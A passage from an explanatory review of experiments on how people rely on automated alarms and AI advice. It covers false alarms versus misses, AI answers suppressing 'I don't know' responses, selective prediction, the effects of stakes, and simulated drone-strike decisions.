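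Students in all four groups also gave the aids' cues too little weight. The bettors had done the same, but here the students also did worse than the aids would have done alone. With the less reliable aids, students reached a d' of 1.46 in their last block of trials, up from 1.41 just before that with no aid. Copying the aids would have given 1.93. With the more reliable aids, they reached 2.39, while copying would have given 3.03.

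### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

One explanation for the asymmetry is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A false alarm interrupts people, and they can quickly see that nothing is wrong, while a miss may go unnoticed for some time or for good. If people judge an alarm by the errors they notice, false alarms will count for more, and may also make them doubt the alarm when it is silent.

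The sounds themselves might also break people's concentration. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times, the perfect aid 40 times and the miss-prone aid eight times. But the researchers measured joystick control before the aid sounded on each trial, so any disruption would have had to carry over from earlier trials.

Rice and McCarley (2011) found the same asymmetry and attributed it to salience. In support of this, the asymmetry shrank when their aid did not announce false alarms as explicit messages. But it persisted in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, where a cue appeared on every trial and students found out about every error, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Visibility may make the asymmetry larger, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people might pay closer attention to alerts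 than to all-clears, even when both are equally easy to see.

They also suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms. Anyone anxious about overlooking something will stop relying on the aid's silence as soon as they doubt the aid for any reason. The scoring gave students no reason to fear misses more, since either error lost them ten points. However, the response buttons were labelled "threat" and "no threat", which may have made a miss seem worse than it was.

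An experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) seems to support the idea that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Lowering an alarm's positive predictive value from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced compliance by about 25%. Lowering its negative predictive value from 0.98 to 0.93, a drop only a quarter as large, had a similar effect on reliance. But the comparison depends on how one measures the drop. The share of alarms that were wrong tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. If people notice the relative increase in errors, the two responses were about equally strong, and there's no need to assume a special fear of misses.

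Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, looked for signs of this fear in what people chose to check. They gave 72 students a similar search for the digit 3, but showed each image for only one second. A student could then give up two points to see it again for three seconds. A correct answer was worth 20 points more than a wrong one, so a second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

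Students bought a second look more often when the aid had found no target than when it had found one. This held even when both kinds of advice were right 80% of the time, as one would expect if the students feared misses. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms often checked both kinds of advice when the researchers presented the task as cancer screening. Students with the same aid and the same points checked much less when the researchers presented the task as sorting tissue into two types.

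The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests, because which advice students checked did not depend significantly on which kind was less reliable. The differences between the aids could therefore have arisen by chance. Students may also have had a simpler reason to check when the aid had found no target. Seeing a 3 confirmed that it was there, but students who failed to see one in a blurred image within a second could not be sure it was absent. That would explain why the preference also appeared when the task was only to sort tissue, where a miss should not have been alarming.

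It is still unclear whether salience or trust causes the asymmetry, according to *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), which reports an experiment on avoiding drone collisions.

### When false alarms do less harm

Rice (2009) found no asymmetry between the effects of false alarms and misses. People searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was right between 55% and 100% of the time. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance.

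More false alarms can even help people perform a second task. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to controlling an aircraft while they watched a traffic display for possible collisions. In each of two experiments, an alert on the display was right about 60 of 80 approaching aircraft. It made ten false alarms and ten misses in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in the second, where its threshold was lower. Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they did the tracking task better.

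The predictive values help explain why. With the lower threshold, the share of alerts that were correct fell only from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%, so the pilots could more safely leave the traffic display unchecked when there was no alert. Dixon and colleagues compared their false-alarm-prone aid with a perfect one, whose silences were always correct, so the false alarms could bring no such benefit. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that accepting more false alarms to get fewer misses can be worthwhile, although they were comparing two separate experiments.

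People do not always adjust their compliance to the quality of an alarm. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested warning sounds with traffic scenes. In its first experiment, the warnings sometimes missed a hazard but never gave a false alarm. The second experiment added false alarms, and participants then ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper notes that some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with less reliable warnings, while others found similar compliance at different rates of false alarms.

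People's opinions about errors can also differ from their behaviour. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites research in which false alarms usually reduced trust less than misses did, although the alarm experiments might suggest the opposite. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. Danger strongly affected the ratings in the first experiment, so the researchers expected people to judge false alarms more leniently than misses in the second. Someone rating an error from outside can think mainly about its consequences, but an operator who has heard 32 false alarms in a session also has to deal with the interruptions. That operator might call each false alarm harmless and still respond more slowly to the next alarm.

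People sometimes give advice too much weight. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people compared faces with the help of an AI. When its prediction was wrong, their performance fell steeply, they were less sensitive, and they usually showed a more liberal response bias. This suggests that they relied on the AI far too much, whereas the students in the digit search would have done better to copy the aid. Mistakes in the face-matching task had no consequences, which may have made people more willing to agree with the AI.

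### Why the betting and alarm studies disagree

Both the bettors and the people using alarms changed their reliance when the quality of the advice changed. The results differed for compliance, which did not change with the AI's reliability in the betting experiment but fell sharply in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

Part of the difference is that people who use alarms can often check them. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid reported a failure after 93% of the genuine alarms, almost as often as students with a perfect aid, but after only 35% of the false ones, because they could read the gauge. Across all its alarms, their compliance was about 67%, compared with 96% for the perfect aid. Much of the fall in compliance came from people discovering that particular alarms were false, though checking slowed their responses. A bettor cannot check the result of a game that hasn't been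 played yet. If she doubts the AI, she can reject its advice to bet, but she cannot check which recommendations are wrong, so she will also reject good ones.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in what people would have done without advice. Someone monitoring a gauge carries on with other work until an alarm interrupts them, so it matters a great deal whether the alarm is genuine. In the betting experiment, the payoffs made betting the natural choice, so the advice that could change people's behaviour was the advice to pass. In both cases, people adjusted most clearly to the quality of the advice that went against what they would otherwise have done.

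This account does not cover the digit search. Targets were present in half the images and both errors carried the same penalty, so neither answer was the natural choice, and the payoffs cannot explain why poor red cues still made people disregard good green ones. A general loss of trust or a fear of misses might explain it. The account would be easy to test in the betting experiment by making losses much larger than wins. People without advice should then pass, and a more reliable AI should increase their compliance.

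## Experiments in which people may answer "I don't know"

The AI in the betting experiment could recommend a pass, and people followed that recommendation more often when the AI was better. Chatbots rarely recommend passing. They usually answer factual questions even when they have little to base an answer on, which leaves the person to decide whether to use it. People can pass on a question by declining to answer or saying "I don't know" when they could guess. This is called judgment suspension, and it is the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer would outweigh the likely benefit of guessing.

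### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Everyone faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. Some worked alone, and others had answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, though they never saw its name. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a model trained mostly on online text would make something up. Step 3.5 Flash got almost all of the questions wrong.

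In Study 1a, participants chose whether to send each question to the model. People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so in Study 1b anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. In that study, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

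The other three experiments added a payment rule for half of the participants, who gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer. Study 3 dropped the confidence question, in case it had encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payment rule at every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically.

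| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

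People answered "I don't know" about as rarely when the AI's answer appeared automatically as when they had to request it. This is relevant to search engines and writing software that display AI suggestions by default.

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the conditions without money at stake, 9.2% of their responses were correct, compared with 27.5% for people without the AI. Giving wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know" would not have reduced the number of correct answers, so the AI must also have kept people from giving some correct answers, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out. Yet in Study 2, without money at stake, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

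Many participants probably just copied the AI. When no money was at stake, they asked for its advice on more than five of the six questions. The participants scored between 7% and 11%, and someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%. Copied answers could earn points because the scoring accepted "green" for the turtle in the film *Momo*, which was one of the stored answers, and "white" for the football uniforms, which another stored answer described as white with blue trim.

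The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as judgment suspension, and counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer. Some blanks may therefore have come from people who didn't try to answer, and copying an AI takes little effort. But low effort probably explains little of the effect, because the gap was about as large when people could gain or lose money.

### What the money changed

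The conditions with money are the better test of whether people pass when they should, because without money at stake, people lose nothing by guessing and have little reason to pass. When people gain as much for a right answer as they lose for a wrong one, they should answer only if their probability of being right is above 0.50.

With money at stake, people without the AI came fairly close to breaking even. Between 42% and 45% of the answers they gave were correct, so under the payment rule they lost about 3 to 7 cents on average over the six questions. People with the AI lost about 36 to 39 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

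Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that people would decline to answer more often when money was at stake, but that this effect would be weaker with the AI. They preregistered this interaction for all three experiments and did not find a statistically significant one in any of them (p = 0.312, 0.506 and 0.784). In Study 3, money raised the share of questions people declined by nine percentage points without the AI and six with it.

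Whether the AI changed the effect of money depends partly on how one measures it. In Study 3, money raised the share of questions people declined to answer from 2% to 8% with the AI and from 32% to 41% without it. The increase was larger in percentage points without the AI, but proportionally larger with it (more than fourfold). The proportional result is the opposite of what the researchers predicted. People with the AI did respond to the stakes, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

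Money also made people use the AI less. The average number of requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Correct answers became more common in all three experiments, even though the AI's answers were no better, so people must have overridden it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI had made people less willing rather than less able to use their own judgment. But they did not record whether people who overrode the AI had looked up the answer elsewhere. They also note that the payments were modest, so larger ones might have had more effect.

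### What wrong advice can show

People who consult a good AI have less reason to say "I don't know", so a fall in judgment suspension is usually hard to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong, so when people said "I don't know" less often, it could not have been because they were better informed.

The experiments show that people can stop passing when passing would be better, but not whether they respond to the AI's reliability, because the AI was almost always wrong in all of them. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually right. People might well behave similarly with such an AI, since participants could learn how reliable theirs was only by recognizing its errors.

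People may also have had good reason to expect better answers from the AI. The researchers put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. Someone used to systems like these could reasonably have expected help with a question about a film. In Fok and Weld's terms, following this AI was inappropriate judged by its outcome, but it may have been a reasonable strategy given what people knew.

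Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that the threshold stayed the same and people wrongly believed they had reached it. With money at stake, people with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5, well above the 50% chance at which answering becomes worthwhile. If these ratings reflected what people believed, their mistake was believing the AI, and most of them were right to answer given that belief.

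People without the AI seem, if anything, to have been more willing to answer when unsure. With money at stake in Study 2, they answered 79% of the questions although their average confidence was only 37.7. These averages are inconclusive because they don't show how confident people were about the questions they declined. A better test would compare how often people with and without the AI answer when they report the same confidence. If the AI lowers the confidence people need before they answer, those who have it should answer more often in that comparison.

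All the questions also concerned the same kind of material. Based on their explanation, Marcoccia and colleagues expect similar results wherever an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they have not yet tested this on other subjects.

### When some of the AI's answers are right

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI's answers were correct. Participants worked on seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has an appealing wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In a well-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

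Participants with the AI could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the appealing wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| Study 1 | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the AI | – | 54% | 53% |
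| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 93% | 80% |
| Correct answers | 46% | 71% | 32% |

Participants' average confidence was 77% with the AI and 65% without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. People were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

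The 80% figure probably overstates how much people gave up their own judgment, because many would have given the AI's wrong answers anyway. People without the AI got more than half of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% without the AI to 32% with its wrong answers is a better measure of the harm. The AI's correct answers raised accuracy by more than its wrong answers lowered it, so people who saw an even mix of the two would have got about 51% right.

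The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds for each problem. On a problem without the AI, the limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. It did not make people more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, which they did 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Correct answers from the AI made up for the lack of time. Under the limit, participants who used the AI on at least two problems got 71% right when it was set to be right. When it was set to be wrong, they got only 12% right, compared with 33% on the problem without the AI.

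In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers after consulting it, compared with 20% for participants who received neither money nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 88%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of the AI. But they got only 46% of the problems right when the AI was set to be wrong, while people with the same incentives got 64% right on a problem without the AI. Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

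Shaw and Nave varied whether each of the AI's answers was right, but everyone who had the AI faced the same chance of a wrong answer, roughly one in two. They did not measure whether people declined to answer. Wrong answers carried no penalty, even when correct ones earned money, so guessing was always worthwhile. These experiments show how people use an AI's answers when they have no reason to pass, while those of Marcoccia and colleagues show that people stop passing even when wrong answers cost money.

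### Comparing the film questions with the bets

In the experiment by Elder et al., an AI that could recommend passing helped people make good decisions about when to pass. People who answered the film questions had an AI that always offered an answer, and they almost stopped passing. This suggests that an AI's effect on passing depends on whether it can recommend a pass. But the two tasks also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

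The film AI was almost always wrong, while the betting AI was useful. The payoffs also favored betting, whereas in the film experiments a wrong answer cost as much as a correct one earned, or neither affected pay. Perhaps the most important difference is that a bettor can always bet without advice, but someone who has never seen *Momo* may have no idea what to write. The AI gives that person an answer to use, which could make them less likely to answer "I don't know" even if they don't think the AI's answer is very likely to be right.

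### When the AI declines to answer

One possible remedy is selective prediction, in which an AI withholds its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers often evaluate it in simulations that assume people will then decide as they would without an AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) challenged that assumption with experiments on wildlife conservation data, in which people's accuracy depended on what they were told about the AI's output. Their accuracy averaged 60.2% when they did not see the AI's prediction and 57.8% when they did.

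Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians. They read descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians did three cases alone and then six with an AI. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The results below compare decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld with similar decisions that clinicians made alone.

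| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still undertreated more patients than they did without an AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment can be worse than overtreatment for these patients.

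When the AI withheld its prediction, the clinicians were worse at telling which patients needed treatment than they were without the AI, and slightly less ready to treat. Calculated from the rates in the table, sensitivity (d') fell from about 0.75 to 0.43, while response bias (c) rose only from about −0.12 to 0.01. Greater caution alone does not explain the change, because it should also have reduced unnecessary treatment below the level without an AI.

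Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition. If so, they treated the AI's refusal to advise as advice to pass. Before the cases with AI, however, these clinicians had to confirm they understood that the AI might or might not assess the condition as present. The predictions the AI did show may also have drawn attention to those conditions and away from the others. The rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher with the AI than without it among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, and two points higher among those who had. The two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so experience may not explain the gap. Everyone did the cases without an AI first, so fatigue could also have contributed.

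When an AI sometimes declines to answer, this may also affect how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. The AI displayed "No advice available" to one group on two of the first six decisions and always gave advice to the other group. Everyone then received good advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% switched to the AI's recommendation if it had sometimes declined, compared with 38% if it had not. Among everyone else, 68% switched if it had declined and 73% if it had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

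Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the mental effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment. They argue that an AI that advises less often reduces this effort for people who think they know the subject. But where the AI declined to advise one group, it advised the other to choose a different good option, even if they had already chosen well. Confident people in the second group may have resisted later advice because the AI had contradicted them for no clear reason. This possibility weakens the comparison between the groups. The experiment also provides little evidence about passing, since participants always had to choose an option.

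Researchers could test whether the AI's ability to recommend a pass explains the difference between the bets and the film questions by giving everyone the same questions and the same penalty for a wrong answer. One AI would always answer, another would display no answer when it was likely to be wrong, and a third would recommend saying "I don't know" in those cases. Each AI would need a more reliable and a less reliable version, and another group would work without an AI. If the explicit recommendation explains the difference, people who receive it should decline more of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, without declining the ones they can answer themselves. This effect should be stronger when the AI is more reliable.

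## Experiments on stakes and on appetite for risk

The people who answered the film questions asked the AI for help less often when a wrong answer cost them $0.10. A doctor or an engineer who takes advice from an AI has far more to lose, and people might become choosier about advice as mistakes become more serious. Merely having an AI might also make people bolder, whatever its quality. Researchers have tested both ideas, though often with small groups and small sums of money.

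### What higher stakes should change

Tripling both the possible gain and the possible loss leaves a rational person's threshold for acting unchanged, but it makes it worth putting more effort into the decision. The bettor with the 85% AI skipped an evening of research that cost 1 because it would have raised her earnings by only 0.46 a round. If she stood to win 30 or lose 15 instead of 10 or 5, the same research would raise her earnings by 1.39 a round, which is more than it costs, so she should do it. The research would then sometimes give her good reason to bet when the AI advised her to pass.

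Higher stakes should make people more selective about which advice they follow if they have some way of checking it. Otherwise, taking more care would not help them tell good advice from bad.

### Two experiments called "Raising the Stakes"

Two papers titled *Raising the Stakes* reached opposite conclusions about how stakes affect people's use of an AI's advice. Haduong and Smith (2024) concluded that people used the advice more appropriately when they had more money to lose, whereas Johnson (2026) found that people with more at stake accepted more wrong advice.

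Haduong and Smith asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the first experiment, 85 people each judged 16 reviews. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Forty received a fixed payment. The other 45 lost $0.80 of a $2 bonus for each mistake on half of the reviews, and $0.10 of a $1 bonus for each mistake on the other half. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was and never found out whether their own answers were right.

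With $0.80 at stake, people who had first disagreed with the AI switched to its correct answers more often than people on fixed pay did (p = 0.008), and kept their own correct answers about as often. With $0.10 at stake, people gave up their own correct answers more often than people on fixed pay did.

These differences were tiny, at 0.023 and −0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1. A difference of 0.023 between two groups of about 40 people could not produce a p-value of 0.008, so the test probably treated every decision as a separate observation. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, and ignoring this makes chance differences look significant. Accuracy did not improve, at 48% on fixed pay, 48% with $0.80 at stake and 49% with $0.10 at stake.

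The task left people little room to improve their decisions. The AI was 86% accurate on the full set of reviews, but Haduong and Smith picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and the participants were close to guessing. People cannot tell good advice from bad by thinking more carefully when neither they nor the AI have much information. The larger bonus may also have seemed unattainable. Participants lost it if they made three mistakes on the eight expensive reviews, and someone who guesses has only a 14% chance of making fewer than three.

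In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its prediction. People with $0.80 at stake no longer switched to correct advice significantly more often than people on fixed pay (p = 0.553). Those with $0.10 at stake again gave up more of their own correct answers. Haduong and Smith suspect that the highlighting was too persuasive.

Johnson's 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in images of invented creatures made of eight blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms. Participants diagnosed the same 40 images twice, first alone and then with an AI that diagnosed 28 of them (70%) correctly. They had practiced on other images that showed the correct answers next to the AI's suggestions, so they had some idea of how often it failed. The low-stakes group of 24 people read that the disease was mild, and they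 could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other 28 read that it was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, and they could earn £4.50.

With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each image but were no more accurate, and they made more mistakes on the images that the AI got wrong. Johnson also looked at cases in which a person had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The median participant kept the correct answer in 33% of these cases when the stakes were high and 42% when they were low. The difference in mistakes was statistically significant and the difference in correct answers kept just missed significance (p = 0.054), but both had an effect size of 0.27. A sample of 52 people is barely large enough to detect effects of this size.

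The raised-stakes group apparently resisted the AI less, which is more surprising because the payment rule gave them a stronger reason to resist it. They lost the whole bonus if their accuracy fell to 75%, and copying the AI every time would have given them 70%. People in the low-stakes group kept part of their bonus as long as they stayed above 60%.

They may not have felt that the stakes were higher. Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, although a median already at the top of the scale cannot show an increase. Using the first round to establish what people thought is also a problem, because someone unsure about an image may answer differently the second time whatever the AI suggests. Johnson's measure counts this as giving way to the AI.

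Johnson also concluded that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought. The estimates seem to support a weaker claim, that taking longer went with better resistance to wrong advice in the low-stakes group and made no visible difference in the raised-stakes group. When decision time was one standard deviation longer, the odds of keeping a correct answer were 3.09 times as high in the low-stakes group. The ratio for the raised-stakes group was 0.32 times that, or about 1. People chose how long to take, and probably took longer over harder images, so even the low-stakes result may not be an effect of thinking longer.

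| | Haduong and Smith, first experiment | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 85 | 52 |
| Higher stakes | $0.80 lost for each error | £4.50 bonus and a life-threatening disease |
| Comparison | Fixed pay | £1.50 bonus and a mild disease |
| AI's reliability | About 50% | 70% |
| Evidence of its reliability | None | Practice with correct answers |
| Accepting correct advice | Slightly more often | No significant difference |
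| Resisting wrong advice | No significant difference | Less often |
| Final accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Haduong and Smith's first experiment, people who could lose money changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the AI's, compared with 11.6% for people on fixed pay. Johnson's participants also seem to have followed the AI more when the stakes were raised. Both results could arise because higher stakes make people slightly more willing to defer to the AI, which looks like an improvement when the advice is right and like overreliance when it is wrong. Neither experiment found the rise in accuracy that would be expected if people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

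Johnson suggests that people who cannot verify their own judgment may defer to an AI under pressure, perhaps because deferring lets them share the responsibility. This is plausible for both tasks, since participants found them hard. The result might have been different if participants could have checked the AI's answer more easily.

Neither experiment reports separate results for advice to act and advice to pass. Such results would be hard to interpret for Johnson's story anyway, because the life-threatening disease makes a miss more serious while the invasive treatment makes a false alarm more serious. It is therefore unclear whether the threshold for diagnosing the disease should go up or down.

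### Making people feel the danger

Researchers cannot put people in real danger, and a few dollars may be a poor substitute. Some have used cover stories that describe danger instead, with mixed results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people followed an automated route planner less when the cover story involved greater driving hazards. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people tended to prefer an automated tool over a human adviser when an attack on their route was more likely. But in that experiment the human's high-risk suggestions always contradicted the record of past attacks, so people had good reason to prefer the tool.

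Virtual reality can make the danger feel more immediate. In one experiment, 65 people in a simulated capsule had to work out from instrument readings which protective coating, if any, a ramp outside needed. They then had to walk out along the ramp, which was either half a meter or 70 meters above the ground. If they had chosen wrongly, the ramp began to crack, and they fell unless they got back in time. An automated aid gave 34 of them the complete diagnosis. It was always correct, but they knew only that it was very reliable and that they should check it every time.

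These people checked more of the readings at 70 meters than at half a meter, as the theory predicts for greater danger. They checked less as the experiment went on, but the decline was much smaller at the greater height. Their ratings of trust in the aid did not differ between the two heights.

The aid never failed, although participants could not have known that it wouldn't. The experiment therefore could not test whether extra checking would have caught an error. Participants also rated the high ramp as less risky at the end than at the start, which suggests that the effect might fade in people who do dangerous work every day.

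Risk may also determine whether trust influences what people do. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) varied risk, reliability and type of error. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to an alarm system. One version of the system was right 90% of the time and another 60%. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others. The high-risk group believed they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they performed poorly.

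False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance. Meyer recommends this separation, but Dixon and colleagues did not find it in their gauge-monitoring task. Chancey's 2016 dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, reports the same separation in an experiment of the same design. People in that experiment also trusted the more reliable system more.

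Chancey and Handley then asked whether reliability affected behaviour through trust. In the high-risk group, false alarms affected compliance partly through people's beliefs about the system's purpose. False alarms also indirectly affected reliance through beliefs about how the system worked, although their overall effect on reliance was not detectable. Neither indirect effect appeared in the low-risk group. Trust did not seem to explain any of the link between misses and reliance.

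So people may respond sensibly to an alarm's record without considering whether they trust it, and trust may matter more when mistakes have consequences. The evidence is limited. Each combination of risk and error type had only about 22 people, and the experimenters measured trust instead of varying it themselves, so something else could have changed both trust and behaviour. The finding still helps explain why trust questionnaires predict behaviour so weakly in experiments where nothing is at stake.

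### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a much graver scenario. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. They then saw eight aerial images of buildings in quick succession, each with a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

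The robot disagreed at random on half of the 12 trials, whether or not the participant was right. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 students, and the second was online with 423 people.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
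| Changed the decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

People would have done best to ignore the robot, but when it contradicted them, they followed it most of the time. They had almost no way to find out how bad it was, because they never learned who had been right, and the robot told them that it could make mistakes but not how many.

Participants could judge the robot's accuracy only by how often it disagreed with them. A participant who knew she was right 72% of the time could have worked out that a robot contradicting her on half the trials was no better than a coin toss. A perfect robot would have contradicted her on only 28% of them. But if she thought she was guessing, she would expect half her answers to be wrong, and even a perfect robot to disagree with her half the time. Participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of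 100 in both experiments, and in the second they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9.

People were also somewhat selective about when they switched to the robot's answer. In the first experiment, those who switched after a disagreement had started with an average confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. In both experiments, people switched less often when their first answer was correct. Switching when unsure was reasonable given what they believed about the robot, but they had very little evidence for that belief.

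People also followed advice to hold fire more readily than advice to fire. In the model of decisions about firing, the odds of a reversal were a little over twice as high for people who had first identified enemies as for those who had first identified civilians. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, participants responded much the same to a life-sized robot in the room and a projection of it. In the second, participants changed 68% of disputed identifications when a humanlike robot talked to them and 65% when a machine displayed its verdict in a text box.

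Everyone in these experiments heard the same grave story, so the results cannot show whether the prospect of killing children made people follow the robot more or less than they would have in a game. The results also do not show what military personnel would do. Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification, and they point out that it was not especially stressful. The experiments do show that a story people take seriously is not enough to make them resist worthless advice. The symbol had already disappeared when the robot spoke, so participants who wanted to be more careful could check only their memory.

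People may be more skeptical of a machine's advice when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants with a robot adviser often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But participants were describing their own reasoning, and people can be influenced by advice without noticing it. Holbrook and colleagues instead measured changed decisions on a question of perception, where a machine's advice may seem more authoritative.

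### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

People could also take more risks without receiving any advice, if they believed that an AI had improved their abilities. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, using the Columbia Card Task, a standard measure of risk-taking.

Kapadia, Tang and John (2026) describe the ordinary version of the card task in *Jokers in the deck*. A player faces 32 cards and knows how many are loss cards, how much each gain card adds to the score and how large the penalty is for turning over a loss card. The round ends when the player stops or turns over a loss card. Players who turn over more cards are taking more risk.

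A player's belief in her own ability should affect how many cards she turns over. Suppose that one of 32 cards is a loss card, which subtracts 250, and the other 31 are gain cards, which add 10 each. By the threshold rule, the next card is worth turning over only if the chance of a gain is above 250/260, or about 0.96. A player who picks at random should stop after about six cards. If she believes that a device halves her chance of hitting the loss card, she should stop after about 19. Turning over 19 cards would look reckless to an observer who knew that the device was useless, but it would follow from her belief.

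Villa and colleagues briefly showed participants the cards face up before shuffling them, so a very attentive person might hope to keep track of the loss cards. Their 30 participants played twice while wearing a cap that recorded brain activity. The researchers told them one time that the cap was part of a system that improved their thinking by playing a sound too high or low to hear, and the other time that the system was off. There was no sound either time. *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, an account by the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes the sham system as AI-controlled and gives the number of participants as 27.

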